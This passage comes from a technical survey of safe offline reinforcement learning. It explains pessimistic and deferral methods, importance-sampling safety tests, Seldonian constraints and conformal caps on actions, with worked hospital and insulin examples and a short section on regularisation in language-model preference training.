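records, the best policy in the fitted model is, with probability at least 1 − δ, within ζ of the best policy in reality. Their grid has 25 situations and 4 actions, with γ = 0.95. Take values up to 1, a margin of 0.1 and an error probability of 5%. The logarithm is then about 25.6 and the factor in front of it is 320,000, so the condition asks for about 8.2 million records of each pair, or 820 million for all 100 pairs.

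The theorem for the copying algorithm is weaker by a factor of two. At 8.2 million records per pair, its margin is 0.2 minus the estimated gain, and a margin of 0.1 with no estimated gain would require about 33 million records per pair. The baseline on this grid earns 0.4 and the best possible policy earns 0.6, so a margin of 0.2 equals the largest possible improvement. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the factor of two is an artefact of the proof.

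Nobody has that many records for a 25-square grid, let alone for a hospital. In the experiments, the threshold was typically between 5 and 20. At N = 20, the first part of the formula is about 128, but no policy can earn more than 1. A bound that large holds for every policy, so the theorem no longer supports a statement such as "at most a 5% chance of doing worse by more than 0.1".

At that threshold, the copying rule still stops the policy from moving towards an action because of one or two lucky records. But the evidence that 20 records are enough comes from simulations, where researchers can try several thresholds and compare the results. A ward can't do that without treating patients. The theorem requires more records partly because it has to allow for the least favourable environment, but 20 is still a small number. For a single decision with a yes-or-no outcome, Hoeffding's inequality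 would subtract 27 percentage points from the observed success rate. A hospital that wants a stated error rate has to get it from a separate test of the finished policy.

The proof also requires that the baseline produced the records, and the algorithm needs the baseline's probabilities as input. Doctors seldom follow a policy that anyone could write down, so a developer would have to estimate one. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can fail. Suppose a situation occurs once in the records, and the doctor happened to give a dangerous drug that doctors choose there one time in a hundred. The estimated baseline gives that drug every time, and the algorithm copies the baseline because the situation has so few records. In one of the paper's small test problems, the copying algorithm found the best policy less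 often as the dataset grew, because rare events began to appear in it. It recovered only when the dataset was very large.

### Uncertainty and distance

Many methods for neural networks use a simpler penalty, based on how much a policy differs from past behaviour. Buckman and colleagues compare this with a penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the ward had randomly assigned each of the three drugs to a third of the patients. A common measure of the distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences in their action probabilities. If the number of patients who took B rose from 300 to 300,000, "always give B" would stay at a distance of 2/3 from the records, while the Hoeffding penalty would fall from 0.07 to 0.002.

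A penalty for distance therefore remains even when there are enough data to identify the best policy, and the method may not reach that policy even with unlimited records. Buckman and colleagues prove that such a penalty amounts to an uncertainty penalty that treats every action as maximally uncertain. In their formulation, the method simply imitates past behaviour once the penalty reaches a fraction 1 − γ of its full strength, or 5% at γ = 0.95. Tuning the strength by comparing the resulting policies would require running them, which the offline setting rules out.

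Suppose a dataset contains a few treatment histories from an excellent doctor and many from a random policy. An algorithm that imitates the average behaviour gets worse as the random histories accumulate, but one that penalises uncertainty still learns from the excellent doctor's patients.

Penalties for distance nevertheless have a practical advantage, because it is far easier for a network to estimate what doctors usually do than to estimate its own error. In 2020, Buckman and colleagues knew of no way to compute a useful measure of uncertainty for neural networks. They recommended research on that problem and expected a solution to make distance-based methods obsolete.

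Staying close to past behaviour can also be too permissive. Some methods allow any action whose recorded probability in a given situation exceeds a threshold. If a situation occurs only once in the records, the action taken there has a recorded probability of 100% and passes any threshold, so the learner relies on a single outcome. Liu and colleagues instead apply the threshold to how often the situation and action occur together. Their algorithm assigns pairs below the threshold a value of zero, the lowest possible when rewards are never negative. Under further assumptions about the function class and the estimated frequencies, its policy performs nearly as well as the best policy that rarely encounters pairs below the threshold.

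Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, add a case in which no strength of penalty works well. Of ten actions, eight are very harmful, one is the best, and one is mediocre but is what the existing policy usually chooses. They test conservative Q-learning, whose penalty favours actions that are common in the data. The method chooses the mediocre action when the penalty is strong and risks choosing a harmful one when it is weak.

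### Changing a few decisions and deferring on the rest

Penalising uncertainty at every step can make an algorithm underrate a good action. Suppose that 500 patients had an operation and 450 survived, but hardly any two went through the same situations during recovery. An algorithm that penalises each later situation for having few records will rate the operation poorly. Yet a single estimate from all 500 patients gives a lower bound of about 85% on the survival rate. Sharma and colleagues built a similar test problem, in which a good first action leads to a "forest" of rarely visited states. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues did poorly on it even with fairly large datasets.

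Their own method looks for decision points, which are situations where the records support a change. An action qualifies in a situation if it meets two conditions:

- The records contain it there at least N times.
- Its estimated value, with the doctors making all later decisions, is at least as high as the average under the doctors' own choices in that situation.

If no action qualifies, the policy returns "defer" and the doctor decides. If at least one does, the algorithm plans ahead by treating the time until the next decision point as a single jump and estimating its length and rewards from the records. The estimated outcome therefore includes the effects of the doctors' decisions during that time, as the real outcome would when the policy is in use. The 500 operations then count as 500 observations of one choice.

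An algorithm that defers also doesn't need an explicit version of the doctors' policy during training, because it hands the decision to a doctor in situations with few records. The copying algorithm has to reproduce the doctors' probabilities in those situations. Evaluating the combined policy still requires access to the doctors' behaviour, through a silent trial or an estimate from records.

Sharma and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss relative to the doctors is at most

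( V / (1 − γ) ) · √( ln( M/δ ) / N )

where M is the number of pairs of situation and action with at least N records. The total number of situations doesn't appear, so adding thousands of rare situations to the description of a patient leaves the bound unchanged. For the grid with γ = 0.95, a margin of 0.1 takes about 304,000 records per pair if all 100 pairs qualify, which is roughly a hundredth of what the copying theorem needs. It is still far more than anyone would collect. At a threshold of 50 the bound is about 4.9 even if only one pair qualifies, on a scale that ends at 1. As with the copying algorithm, a threshold that people can afford leaves the theorem with nothing to guarantee.

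With a threshold of 50, an action slightly worse than what the doctors usually do can still qualify by luck, because the second condition compares averages without subtracting a margin for uncertainty. For 50 patients and a yes-or-no outcome, the margin from Hoeffding's inequality would be 17 percentage points.

When measurements are continuous, no two patients match exactly, so the algorithm counts records within a fixed distance instead. This version looks only one decision ahead and assumes that doctors make all the later ones. Sharma and colleagues applied it to intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, and with a threshold of 50 it deferred more than 95% of the time. Clinicians can review a short list of proposed changes much more easily than a complete treatment policy. However, the policy leaves most of the doctors' mistakes uncorrected, since a deferral shows only that the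 records don't support a better choice. It also needs someone who is free to decide when it defers, such as a doctor on a ward, and a remote plant run by an automatic controller may have no such person.

### Whether pessimism is the best rule

All these methods favour what the records support, yet in the one-off choices that Xiao and colleagues study, neutral and optimistic rules also come close to the lowest possible worst-case regret. With the number of records per drug fixed, no rule can push its worst-case regret below a constant times 1/√n, where n is the count for the least-recorded drug. On the ward without C, that drug is B, with ten patients. Another million records of A would not change this limit, because the worst case covers every possible survival rate, including those that make B much better or much worse than A. A rule therefore does not score better on worst-case regret by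 favouring the well-recorded drug.

Xiao and colleagues therefore try dividing a rule's regret in each possible world by how hard it would be to estimate the best action's value if we knew which action was best. If A is the best drug and saves 80% of patients, an estimate from 990 patients is typically off by about one point. If B is the best and saves 90%, an estimate from ten patients is typically off by about seven. A rule that picks B when B saves only 70% loses 10 points, about ten times the typical error. A rule that stays with A when B saves 90% also loses 10 points, but this is only about 1.4 times the typical error.

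By this measure the pessimistic rule is nearly optimal, because its ratio never exceeds a constant times the square root of the logarithm of the total number of records. The ratios for the neutral and optimistic rules can exceed that limit by any factor. Jin and colleagues' proof that pessimistic value iteration is nearly optimal also divides the shortfall by the uncertainty along the best policy's path. The two papers therefore agree on the mathematics but differ on whether to call a rule optimal when its optimality depends on that division.

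The weighted measure builds in a preference, because it penalizes a learner less for missing a good treatment that few patients received. That preference suits a ward that already has a tolerable treatment, but plain regret is a better measure when current care saves almost nobody. Xiao and colleagues also mention an older argument from decision theory, which derives worst-case choice from axioms about people who dislike uncertainty. It, too, applies only to people who accept the axioms.

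### The same dispute in language models

Developers often train language models on a fixed set of comparisons in which people marked the better of two answers. The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this training. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which takes the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the new model than under the reference model, and averages it over the new model's answers. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that this penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting to the comparisons. An answer that becomes 1,000 times likelier counts as only ln 1,000, or about 7, in the average.

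Huang and colleagues add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio itself, so the same answer counts as about 1,000. Adding it requires changing one line of direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on the comparisons without a separate scoring model. The guarantee then requires the data to cover only one good policy well, as in pessimistic value iteration. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) notes that earlier methods with guarantees of this kind required confidence sets that nobody could compute in practice.

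*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that a neutral learner, which takes its estimates at face value and computes no confidence bounds, also needs good coverage of only one policy. The number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall, so ten times the accuracy takes ten times the data. The result applies when the goal includes the KL penalty. The best policy for such a goal multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(η × score), where a larger η means a weaker penalty, and then rescales. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than e^η times as likely as it was under the reference model. This limits how far any candidate policy can be from the reference model, so a reference model with good coverage covers them all.

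*On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) compares the known upper bounds on how much data neutral and pessimistic learning need. The bound for neutral learning contains the factor e^η, where η grows as the penalty for moving away from the reference model weakens. This factor is about 2.7 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 10. The bound for pessimistic learning has no such exponential factor and depends on how well the data cover the best policy. Because these are upper bounds, a neutral learner may need less data than they indicate. They suggest that pessimism is unnecessary when a strong penalty already keeps the policy near the reference model, but that the case for it gets stronger as developers weaken the penalty.

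## Testing a policy statistically before it is used

A hospital can test a learned policy with a stated error rate by holding back some records and evaluating the finished policy on them. The test uses records of patients whom doctors treated by other rules to estimate what the policy would achieve, then subtracts a margin for chance. It works the same way however conservative the learning algorithm was.

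### Reweighting the records

The basic estimator is *importance sampling*. It multiplies each patient's total reward R, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, by an importance weight w:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H) / b(a_H|s_H)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy takes action a in state s, b(a|s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy, and H is the number of decisions. The product w × R is the *importance-weighted return*, and its average over the records estimates the new policy's value.

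The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of how the patient responds. The patient's responses follow the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. The weight therefore equals P_π(τ)/P_b(τ), the probability of the trajectory τ under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Averaging over the records gives

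Σ P_b(τ) · [P_π(τ) / P_b(τ)] · R(τ) = Σ P_π(τ) · R(τ) = V(π)

The estimate is therefore unbiased and does not require a model of the illness. But the first sum includes only trajectories that the behaviour policy can produce. If the new policy sometimes prescribes drug C, which no doctor has ever given, importance sampling omits the rewards of patients who would receive it, as if the drug saved nobody. Thomas and colleagues note that the estimate is then too low on average.

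### How ten decisions use up ten thousand records

Suppose doctors make ten decisions per patient, each time choosing between two treatments with equal probability. A candidate policy always picks the same treatment in a given state. A patient's record matches the policy only if the doctors made the policy's choice all ten times, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Of 10,000 records, about ten match. Each gets a weight of 1,024, and all the others get zero.

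If the candidate policy would save 80% of patients, the estimate is correct on average but varies widely. Eight survivors among the matching records give an estimate of 82%, five give 51%, and ten give an impossible 102%. The estimate exceeds 100% about a quarter of the time, and its typical error is 29 percentage points.

*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. In this example it returns the survival rate among the matching patients, which can't exceed 100% and has a typical error of about 13 points. In general it is biased, but the bias vanishes as records accumulate. *Step-wise importance sampling* weights each reward only by the decisions up to that point, so a reward after the third decision gets a weight of at most 8. That doesn't help when the only reward is survival at the end. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy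 Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the variance of even the step-wise version easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

Smaller changes are much easier to evaluate. If the candidate picks its preferred treatment 60% of the time instead of always, each ratio is 1.2 or 0.8, and the largest possible weight is about 6. The 10,000 records then provide roughly as much information as records from 6,800 patients treated under the candidate.

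### One candidate, one test

The high-confidence policy improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues builds a safety test on these weighted returns. Given the user's performance floor and error probability δ, it proceeds as follows:

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Search the training set for one candidate policy. Among policies that seem likely to pass the test, take the one with the highest estimated value. If there are none, take the one with the highest predicted lower bound.
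3. Compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value from the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the floor, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

With few records, the search tends to find a candidate that looks excellent on the training set and then fails the test. This wastes the data, though it does not harm patients. Thomas and colleagues therefore also search among mixtures that follow a new policy with probability α and the current one otherwise, choosing α by cross-validation within the training set. At α = 0.2, the ten-decision candidate that always picks one treatment becomes the 60% policy above.

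The test set must not be used to choose the candidate. If a hospital tested two policies on the same records, each with a 5% chance of passing wrongly, and used whichever passed, its chance of using a bad policy could reach 10%. With 20 bad policies and independent errors, the chance that at least one would pass is 64%, and a search may compare thousands. The same problem arises if staff see a candidate fail, adjust it and test it again on the same records.

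Thomas and colleagues also describe Daedalus, an incremental version that deploys each accepted policy, collects new trajectories and searches again. The variant they recommend keeps old test data for later rounds, even though earlier test results have by then influenced which policies are tested. They expected the resulting bias to be small compared with the conservatism of their strictest bound.

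Even with a clean split, δ limits how often the procedure returns a bad policy, not what fraction of the returned policies are bad. Suppose 100 hospitals run the algorithm, 90 of the candidates fall below the floor, and the test passes 5% of the bad candidates and half of the good ones. It will pass about five good policies and four or five bad ones. Almost half of the policies in use would be below the floor, even though the guarantee held. Hospitals therefore still benefit from a careful learning method, which supplies better candidates.

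### Three ways to compute the bound

Thomas and colleagues compare three bounds. The strictest is a *concentration inequality*, which holds for any distribution of weighted returns. It first replaces every weighted return above a cutoff c with c. If Ȳ is the average after this step, s² the variance and n the number of test trajectories, the bound is

Ȳ − √( 2s² · ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / ( 3(n − 1) )

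Cutting off large values at c can only lower the average, so the result is still a valid lower bound, and a smaller c shrinks the last term. The algorithm picks c using a twentieth of the test data and computes the bound from the rest.

For the candidate that matches one record in 1,024, the last term alone is 0.88 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The true value is 0.80, so the bound will usually be below zero and provide no useful guarantee. A cutoff doesn't help because all the nonzero returns are equal. Getting the bound within ten points of the true value would take about 770,000 records. For the 60% policy, 10,000 records bring the bound within three points if 80% of patients survive under either treatment.

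The other two bounds need less data because they assume more. Student's t-test treats the average weighted return as normally distributed. The bootstrap resamples the recorded returns 2,000 times, with replacement, and uses the spread of the averages. Thomas and colleagues use a version that corrects for skew. Thomas checked all three bounds in a million trials, with an allowed error rate of 5%, on artificial data with a long upper tail like that of weighted returns.

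| Bound | Added assumption | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration inequality | None | Zero |
| t-test | The average is normally distributed | Well below 5% in small samples, near 5% in large ones |
| Bootstrap | The sample resembles the full distribution | Slightly above 5% |

The t-test is conservative in small samples because such samples usually contain none of the rare large weights. With 500 records in the ten-decision example, there is a 61% chance that none matches the candidate, in which case the estimate is zero. Neither approximate bound guarantees the stated error rate, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use either one "semi-safe".

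The algorithm was tested on mountain car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With 50 trajectories, no change passed the test based on the concentration inequality. Improvements passed with 900, or with 400 when the search used cross-validation. The t-test needed fewer trajectories and the bootstrap fewest, and with 5,000 all three led to an optimal policy. In the incremental experiments, improvements passed the bootstrap test with as few as 50 trajectories.

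The incremental experiments also covered a small grid and a task of choosing advertisements for website visitors, based on a large company's data. On mountain car, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, and on the other two tasks it never did. The advertising result is weak evidence because it comes from only ten trials. If 5% of trials contained an error, a set of ten would still contain no errors about 60% of the time.

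Thomas also gives an advertising example in which a strict bound greatly understates a policy's performance. The existing policy had a click rate of 0.432%. The 95% lower bound for a new policy, calculated from 100,000 trajectories, was 0.447%, just enough to justify a switch. Thomas treats 0.496% as the new policy's true rate, which is a relative improvement of about 15%, compared with about 3% at the lower bound.

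### Estimates that use a model

Importance sampling discards a patient's entire record if one decision conflicts with a deterministic candidate. *Fitted Q evaluation* learns from individual decisions instead. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it to check whether policies learned from old data would satisfy limits on their behaviour, such as staying in lane in a driving simulator. It repeats a regression on the same records with the target

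target = r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the candidate would take in the next state. After enough rounds, the average of Q(s, π(s)) over the patients' starting states estimates the candidate's value. Unlike fitted Q iteration, the method takes no maximum over actions, so it doesn't seek out overrated ones, but it can still overrate an untried action if the candidate chooses it.

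In the ten-decision example, half of the 100,000 recorded decisions agree with the candidate, and all of them can inform the regression. The method also doesn't need the doctors' action probabilities, but it assumes that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next, that the records cover the situations the candidate would reach, and that the regression can represent the values it is fitting. Importance sampling doesn't need the first or last assumption. Jiang and Li point out that the bias from an unsuitable regression is generally hard to measure from the data. A bootstrap shows how much the estimate varies between samples, but not whether every sample leads to the same wrong answer.

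*Doubly robust* estimation starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences. Working backwards from the last decision, the estimate for each trajectory is

estimate = V̂(s) + ρ · ( r + γ · next estimate − Q̂(s, a) )

Here V̂(s) is the model's prediction under the candidate, Q̂(s, a) is its prediction for the recorded action, and ρ is the ratio π(a|s)/b(a|s) for this decision.

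Suppose a ward gives drugs A and B at random with equal probability. The candidate policy always gives B, which saves 90% of patients, but the model predicts 85%. Every patient on A contributes 0.85 to the estimate. A patient on B who survives contributes 0.85 + 2 × (1 − 0.85) = 1.15, and one who dies contributes 0.85 − 2 × 0.85 = −0.85. The average is 0.90, so the weights have corrected the model's error. Importance sampling has the same average but more than five times the variance.

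The doubly robust estimate is unbiased even with a poor model if the action probabilities are known and the model is fitted on separate records. If the probabilities also have to be estimated, the estimate still approaches the true value as the number of records grows, provided that either the probabilities or the model is correct, hence the name. A good model removes only the variance that comes from the doctors' choice of action. Random variation in how patients respond remains, and the weights can amplify it. When Jiang and Li used the estimator in a safe-improvement algorithm, the algorithm accepted good policies more readily than it did with importance sampling, with the same protection against bad ones. The most accurate estimator varies with the task and can be identified only in experiments where the policy's true value is known.

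### Limits on specific harms

A floor on average reward may not prevent a particular harm. An insulin policy could raise its reward by preventing many hours of high blood sugar while causing a few more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user limit such harms separately from the reward. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it satisfies

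Pr( g(returned solution) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

for every measure of undesirable behaviour g that the user specifies. For a policy, g can be the average safety score under current treatment minus the average under the new policy. If the score is −1 for a day with dangerously low blood sugar and 0 for any other day, the constraint forbids making such days more frequent. A doctor only has to recognise a bad day, and doesn't need to know which policies cause one. High-confidence policy improvement is the special case in which the only undesirable behaviour is a drop in reward.

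Algorithms that rely on an approximation such as the t-test are *quasi-Seldonian*. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) presents them as a compromise, because exact guarantees tend to require impractical amounts of data.

Thomas and colleagues tested a quasi-Seldonian algorithm on a simulated adult with type 1 diabetes. The policy sets the insulin dose before a meal:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

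CF and CR are personal settings. When blood glucose is 50 mg/dL above target and a meal contains 60 g of carbohydrate, CF = 12.5 and CR = 10 give a dose of 10 units of insulin. Changing the settings to CF = 10 and CR = 8.5 raises the dose to 12 units, and these lower settings often caused low blood sugar in the simulator.

The simulated patient used a random pair of settings each day, within a range that a physician might choose. The algorithm evaluated 27 narrower ranges, each covering a quarter of the original. Because the settings stayed fixed all day, each day's weight contained one ratio instead of a product over many doses, and about a quarter of the days matched each range. With so few candidates, the algorithm didn't split the data. It divided the 5% error allowance by 28, to cover 27 lower bounds for the candidates and one upper bound for current treatment.

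In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned settings that increased low blood sugar, as measured by a score that penalised deeper lows more heavily. It sometimes found an improvement with one month of data and always did with about five months. A comparison algorithm without the constraint often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, even though its reward already penalised lows more than highs. The constraint added little delay, since the unconstrained algorithm only became safe in 95% of trials at roughly 75 days, when the constrained one also began returning solutions frequently.

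The result depends on the settings varying from day to day. If a patient always used the same pair, the data would provide no evidence about any other pair, and the algorithm could not approve any policy. Thomas and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of principle and say that nobody should use the learned policies directly in a clinic.

### Testing during learning

The hospital must also decide when to stop learning and run the test. *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (Radi, Hanna and colleagues, 2022) repeats the test as new records arrive. Each round adds some trajectories to the training set, updates the policy and uses fresh test trajectories to compute a bootstrap lower bound on its average reward. Learning stops when this bound exceeds the average reward of the policy that produced the data. That policy's action probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from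 the test data.

*Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning* (Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor, 2024) tested learned policies on mountain car, a simulated task, using 20 trajectories for training and 280 for testing in each round. Weighted importance sampling never detected that the learned policies had become better than the old one. A bound based on a model of the car's movement and a doubly robust bound both detected the improvement, by the fourth round for one learning method. The results followed the same pattern on a second simulated task.

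Abdelwahed and colleagues also applied the method to hospital records of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doubly robust bound put the learned policy above the doctors' average, while the importance-sampling and model-based bounds did not, and it is impossible to tell from the records which was right. They had too few patients for a fresh test set in each of the 20 rounds, so they reused one set and acknowledged that the stated confidence no longer strictly held.

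Fresh data make each round's test valid, but the chance of an error still grows with the number of rounds. If all the candidates in ten rounds were slightly worse than current practice, a loop that stopped as soon as one passed the test could deploy a worse policy up to 40% of the time. Dividing δ by the planned number of rounds would keep that probability below 5%, but would make each test stricter.

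### Maximising the bound itself

*Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the lower bound as the learning goal for a bus service whose vehicles may leave the fixed route to collect passengers who request a detour. The bound is slow to compute, and its cutoff makes it flat in places, so it is hard to maximize directly. Hi-CoLA therefore makes many small changes to the current policy, computes the 90% concentration bound for each variant from the recorded trips, and trains a neural network to predict the bound from the policy's parameters. It then adjusts the policy to raise the predicted bound, stopping when the new policy is a set distance from the current one. The operator can deploy the result, record new trips and repeat the process.

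In a simulation with nine stops, Kang and colleagues compared hourly ridership in the worst 5% of cases. The original policy averaged 57.1 passengers, Daedalus 57.5, conservative Q-learning 62.0 and Hi-CoLA 63.5. When the original policy made detours at random, Hi-CoLA still reached 63.4, while conservative Q-learning fell to 55.7. They also simulated a real Chicago route on which the bus originally stayed on its fixed path 99% of the time, and performance improved steadily during training. Data with so few detours allow only small policy changes, because a candidate that made the detour half the time would give each recorded detour a weight of 50.

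These are good results for a learning method, but they don't establish the 90% guarantee. The bound holds for a policy chosen without looking at the trips, whereas Hi-CoLA searches for the policy with the highest estimated bound on those same trips. This favours policies whose bounds are too high by chance, and the network's predictions add further errors. The paper describes no separate test of the final policy. An operator could add one by holding back some trips, as Thomas and colleagues did in 2015, and using them to compute the bound once for the finished policy.

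### What the certificate takes for granted

Even a correctly run test depends on the future resembling the past. Thomas and colleagues noted that companies often retrain advertising policies daily because visitors' behaviour changes. If a hospital spends three years collecting enough records for a tight bound, the earliest ones may describe patients it no longer sees and treatments it no longer uses.

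Importance weights also require the probabilities with which the behaviour policy chose its actions. If a computer chose the actions, it can log these probabilities. If doctors chose them, an analyst has to estimate the probabilities, and small errors multiply over a sequence of decisions. For example, if doctors chose the candidate policy's treatment 50% of the time and the analyst estimates 45%, the weight after ten decisions is 2.9 times too large. A policy that saves 30% of patients would then appear to save 86%. Weighted importance sampling removes an error that is the same for every patient, but not one that varies between patients.

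Finally, the doctors' choices must not depend on anything that affects the outcome but is missing from the records. If doctors gave drug B mainly to patients who looked stronger, and nobody wrote that down, the patients on B would have done better than the others on any drug. The weights can't correct for a difference that isn't in the records, and more patients would only tighten the bound around the wrong value.

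## Limiting harmful actions while the policy runs

A policy can pass a test of average reward and still seriously harm some patients. Suppose a strong drug damages the kidneys of 10% of patients, compared with 1% for the standard drug, but gets patients home four days sooner on average, even counting the extra weeks in hospital for those with kidney damage. Doctors give the strong drug to 2% of patients, and a learned policy would give it to 60%. If the reward measures only length of stay, the policy looks like a clear improvement, because it shortens the average stay by 2.3 days. It also raises the rate of kidney damage from about 1.2% to 6.4%.

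The hospital could set a separate limit of 3% on kidney damage. The Seldonian test of Thomas and colleagues would then usually reject the policy, so patients would get no benefit from it. But the ward could give the strong drug to up to 22% of patients, far more than doctors do now, and still stay within the limit.

### A cap on each action

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calculate how much of this partial freedom the data justify. Their method starts from a safe policy, meaning one whose average harm is already within the user's limit:

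1. Run the safe policy and record each situation, each action and the resulting loss, here 1 for kidney damage and 0 otherwise.
2. Set some records aside for calibration, and use the rest to train a new policy by any method.
3. Ask the user for a risk tolerance α, the highest acceptable average loss.
4. Use the calibration records to choose a cap β on how many times likelier the new policy may make any action.
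5. Run the new policy with the cap in force.

The capped policy takes action a in situation x with a probability proportional to

min( π_new(a|x), β · π_safe(a|x) )

The safe policy gives the strong drug 2% of the time, and the new policy gives it 60% of the time. A cap of 5 limits this to five times the safe policy's rate, or 10%. The standard drug keeps its 40%, because its limit, five times 98%, is higher. The two shares now add up to 50%, so renormalising doubles both, and the strong drug ends up at 20%. That is ten times its share under the safe policy, despite the cap of 5.

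| Cap β | Strong drug before renormalising | Strong drug after renormalising | Kidney damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8% | 2% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 20% | 33% | 4.0% |
| 30 | 60% | 60% | 6.4% |

The program applies the cap at run time by *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β·π_safe/π_new). If it rejects the action, it draws again. At a cap of 5, it accepts one in six draws of the strong drug and every draw of the standard drug. Out of 100 draws, it accepts about 10 of the strong drug and 40 of the standard one, so the strong drug makes up 20% of accepted draws, as in the table. This method avoids adding up the probabilities of all possible actions, which would be impossible if the actions were sentences or protein sequences. A user can change the tolerance without retraining either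 policy.

Any cap multiplied by zero is zero, so the method never prescribes a drug that the safe policy never uses, such as Drug C from the first ward.

### Choosing the cap from the records

Importance weights let the hospital estimate the harm under each cap from the safe policy's records, and it could choose the largest cap with an estimate of 3% or less. Suppose there are 1,000 calibration patients, of whom 20 received the strong drug, and the standard drug's 1% rate is already well established. Typically, two of the 20 would have kidney damage, but there is a 12% chance that none do. If none do, even the uncapped policy appears to satisfy the limit, and the hospital would release it. Averaged over all possible outcomes for the 20 patients, this procedure leads to kidney damage in 3.8% of future patients. The rate is this high because searching for the largest cap favours caps whose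 estimates are too low, just as searching for the best drug favours drugs with lucky results.

Prinster and colleagues make two changes. They add an imaginary patient who has the worst possible loss and the largest importance weight the cap permits. They also search upwards from the smallest cap and stop at the first one whose adjusted estimate exceeds α, even if a larger cap would pass. If two of the 20 patients had kidney damage, the adjusted search yields a cap of about 3.4, which gives the strong drug to 14% of patients. Averaged over all possible outcomes for the 20, the rate of kidney damage falls to 2.8%, within the limit.

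The imaginary patient stands in for the next real one, whose outcome nobody knows yet. The proof compares the chosen cap with the cap that the same search would pick if it could also see the next patient's outcome. That better-informed cap keeps the average loss within α, and the chosen cap is never larger. A smaller cap isn't always safer, however, and the chosen cap still depends on which patients happened to be in the calibration set. The guarantee therefore contains an extra term:

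average loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) · ε

B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in the cap when one record replaces another. The theorem takes ε as given. With α at 3% and B at 1, an ε of only 1% raises the bound to almost 4%. On the ward, one fewer case of kidney damage among the 20 patients would raise the cap from 3.4 to 5.8, so the hospital would want many more records of the strong drug before relying on the bound.

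The method also requires the safe policy's action probabilities, which doctors can't supply, and a mix of situations that doesn't change. A sequence of treatments breaks the second requirement, because today's dose affects the patient's condition tomorrow. A hospital could count a whole course of treatment as one action, but it would then have to multiply the importance weights across decisions, as in the ten-decision example. If the calibration data come from several rounds of deployment, computing the exact weights requires a sum over every order in which the records could have arrived. Prinster and colleagues use an approximation instead, which their theorem doesn't cover.

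### Three experiments

The first experiment tests the calibration step without a cap on a policy. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered questions from a collection of about 4,850 medical queries, GPT-4o split the answers into separate claims, and a filter dropped claims below a confidence threshold. Raising the threshold can increase the share of false claims, because the filter may remove true ones first, and earlier versions of the calibration method could not handle this directly. Prinster and colleagues tested 20 limits on the share of false claims, between 0.5% and 10%. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the share stayed at or below every limit, and the filter kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives. GPT-3.5-Turbo also labelled claims as false by comparing them with reference answers, so the limits apply to its labels.

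In the second experiment, a program chose which records to learn from next, from datasets on robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. Prinster and colleagues invented a constraint that made unusual records likely to be off limits, and set the tolerance for violations at 20%. The program started with 48 records and made ten further choices. With the cap, it stayed within the tolerance and its prediction error fell, in some cases further than without the cap.

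The third experiment is the hardest test of the cap. A small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial function modelled on protein design scored them. Without a cap, more than 80% of the proposals soon broke the function's rules. The cap limited this share while scores continued to improve. Tolerances above 60% led to slightly better scores than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. But a tolerance of 60% makes sense only when each failure wastes just one inexpensive test. The experiments don't show how well the cap works at the rates of a few percent that a hospital would care about, where a calibration set contains only a handful of harmful outcomes.

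### Removing actions not shown to be safe

The cap still allows a dangerous action some of the time. A *shield* removes it altogether by listing the permitted actions in each state. Shields usually require an accurate model of the risks, but Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build one from a fixed dataset in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The user marks the unsafe states and the target states, and specifies which states can follow each action. The method then estimates the probability of each transition as an interval around its frequency in the dataset.

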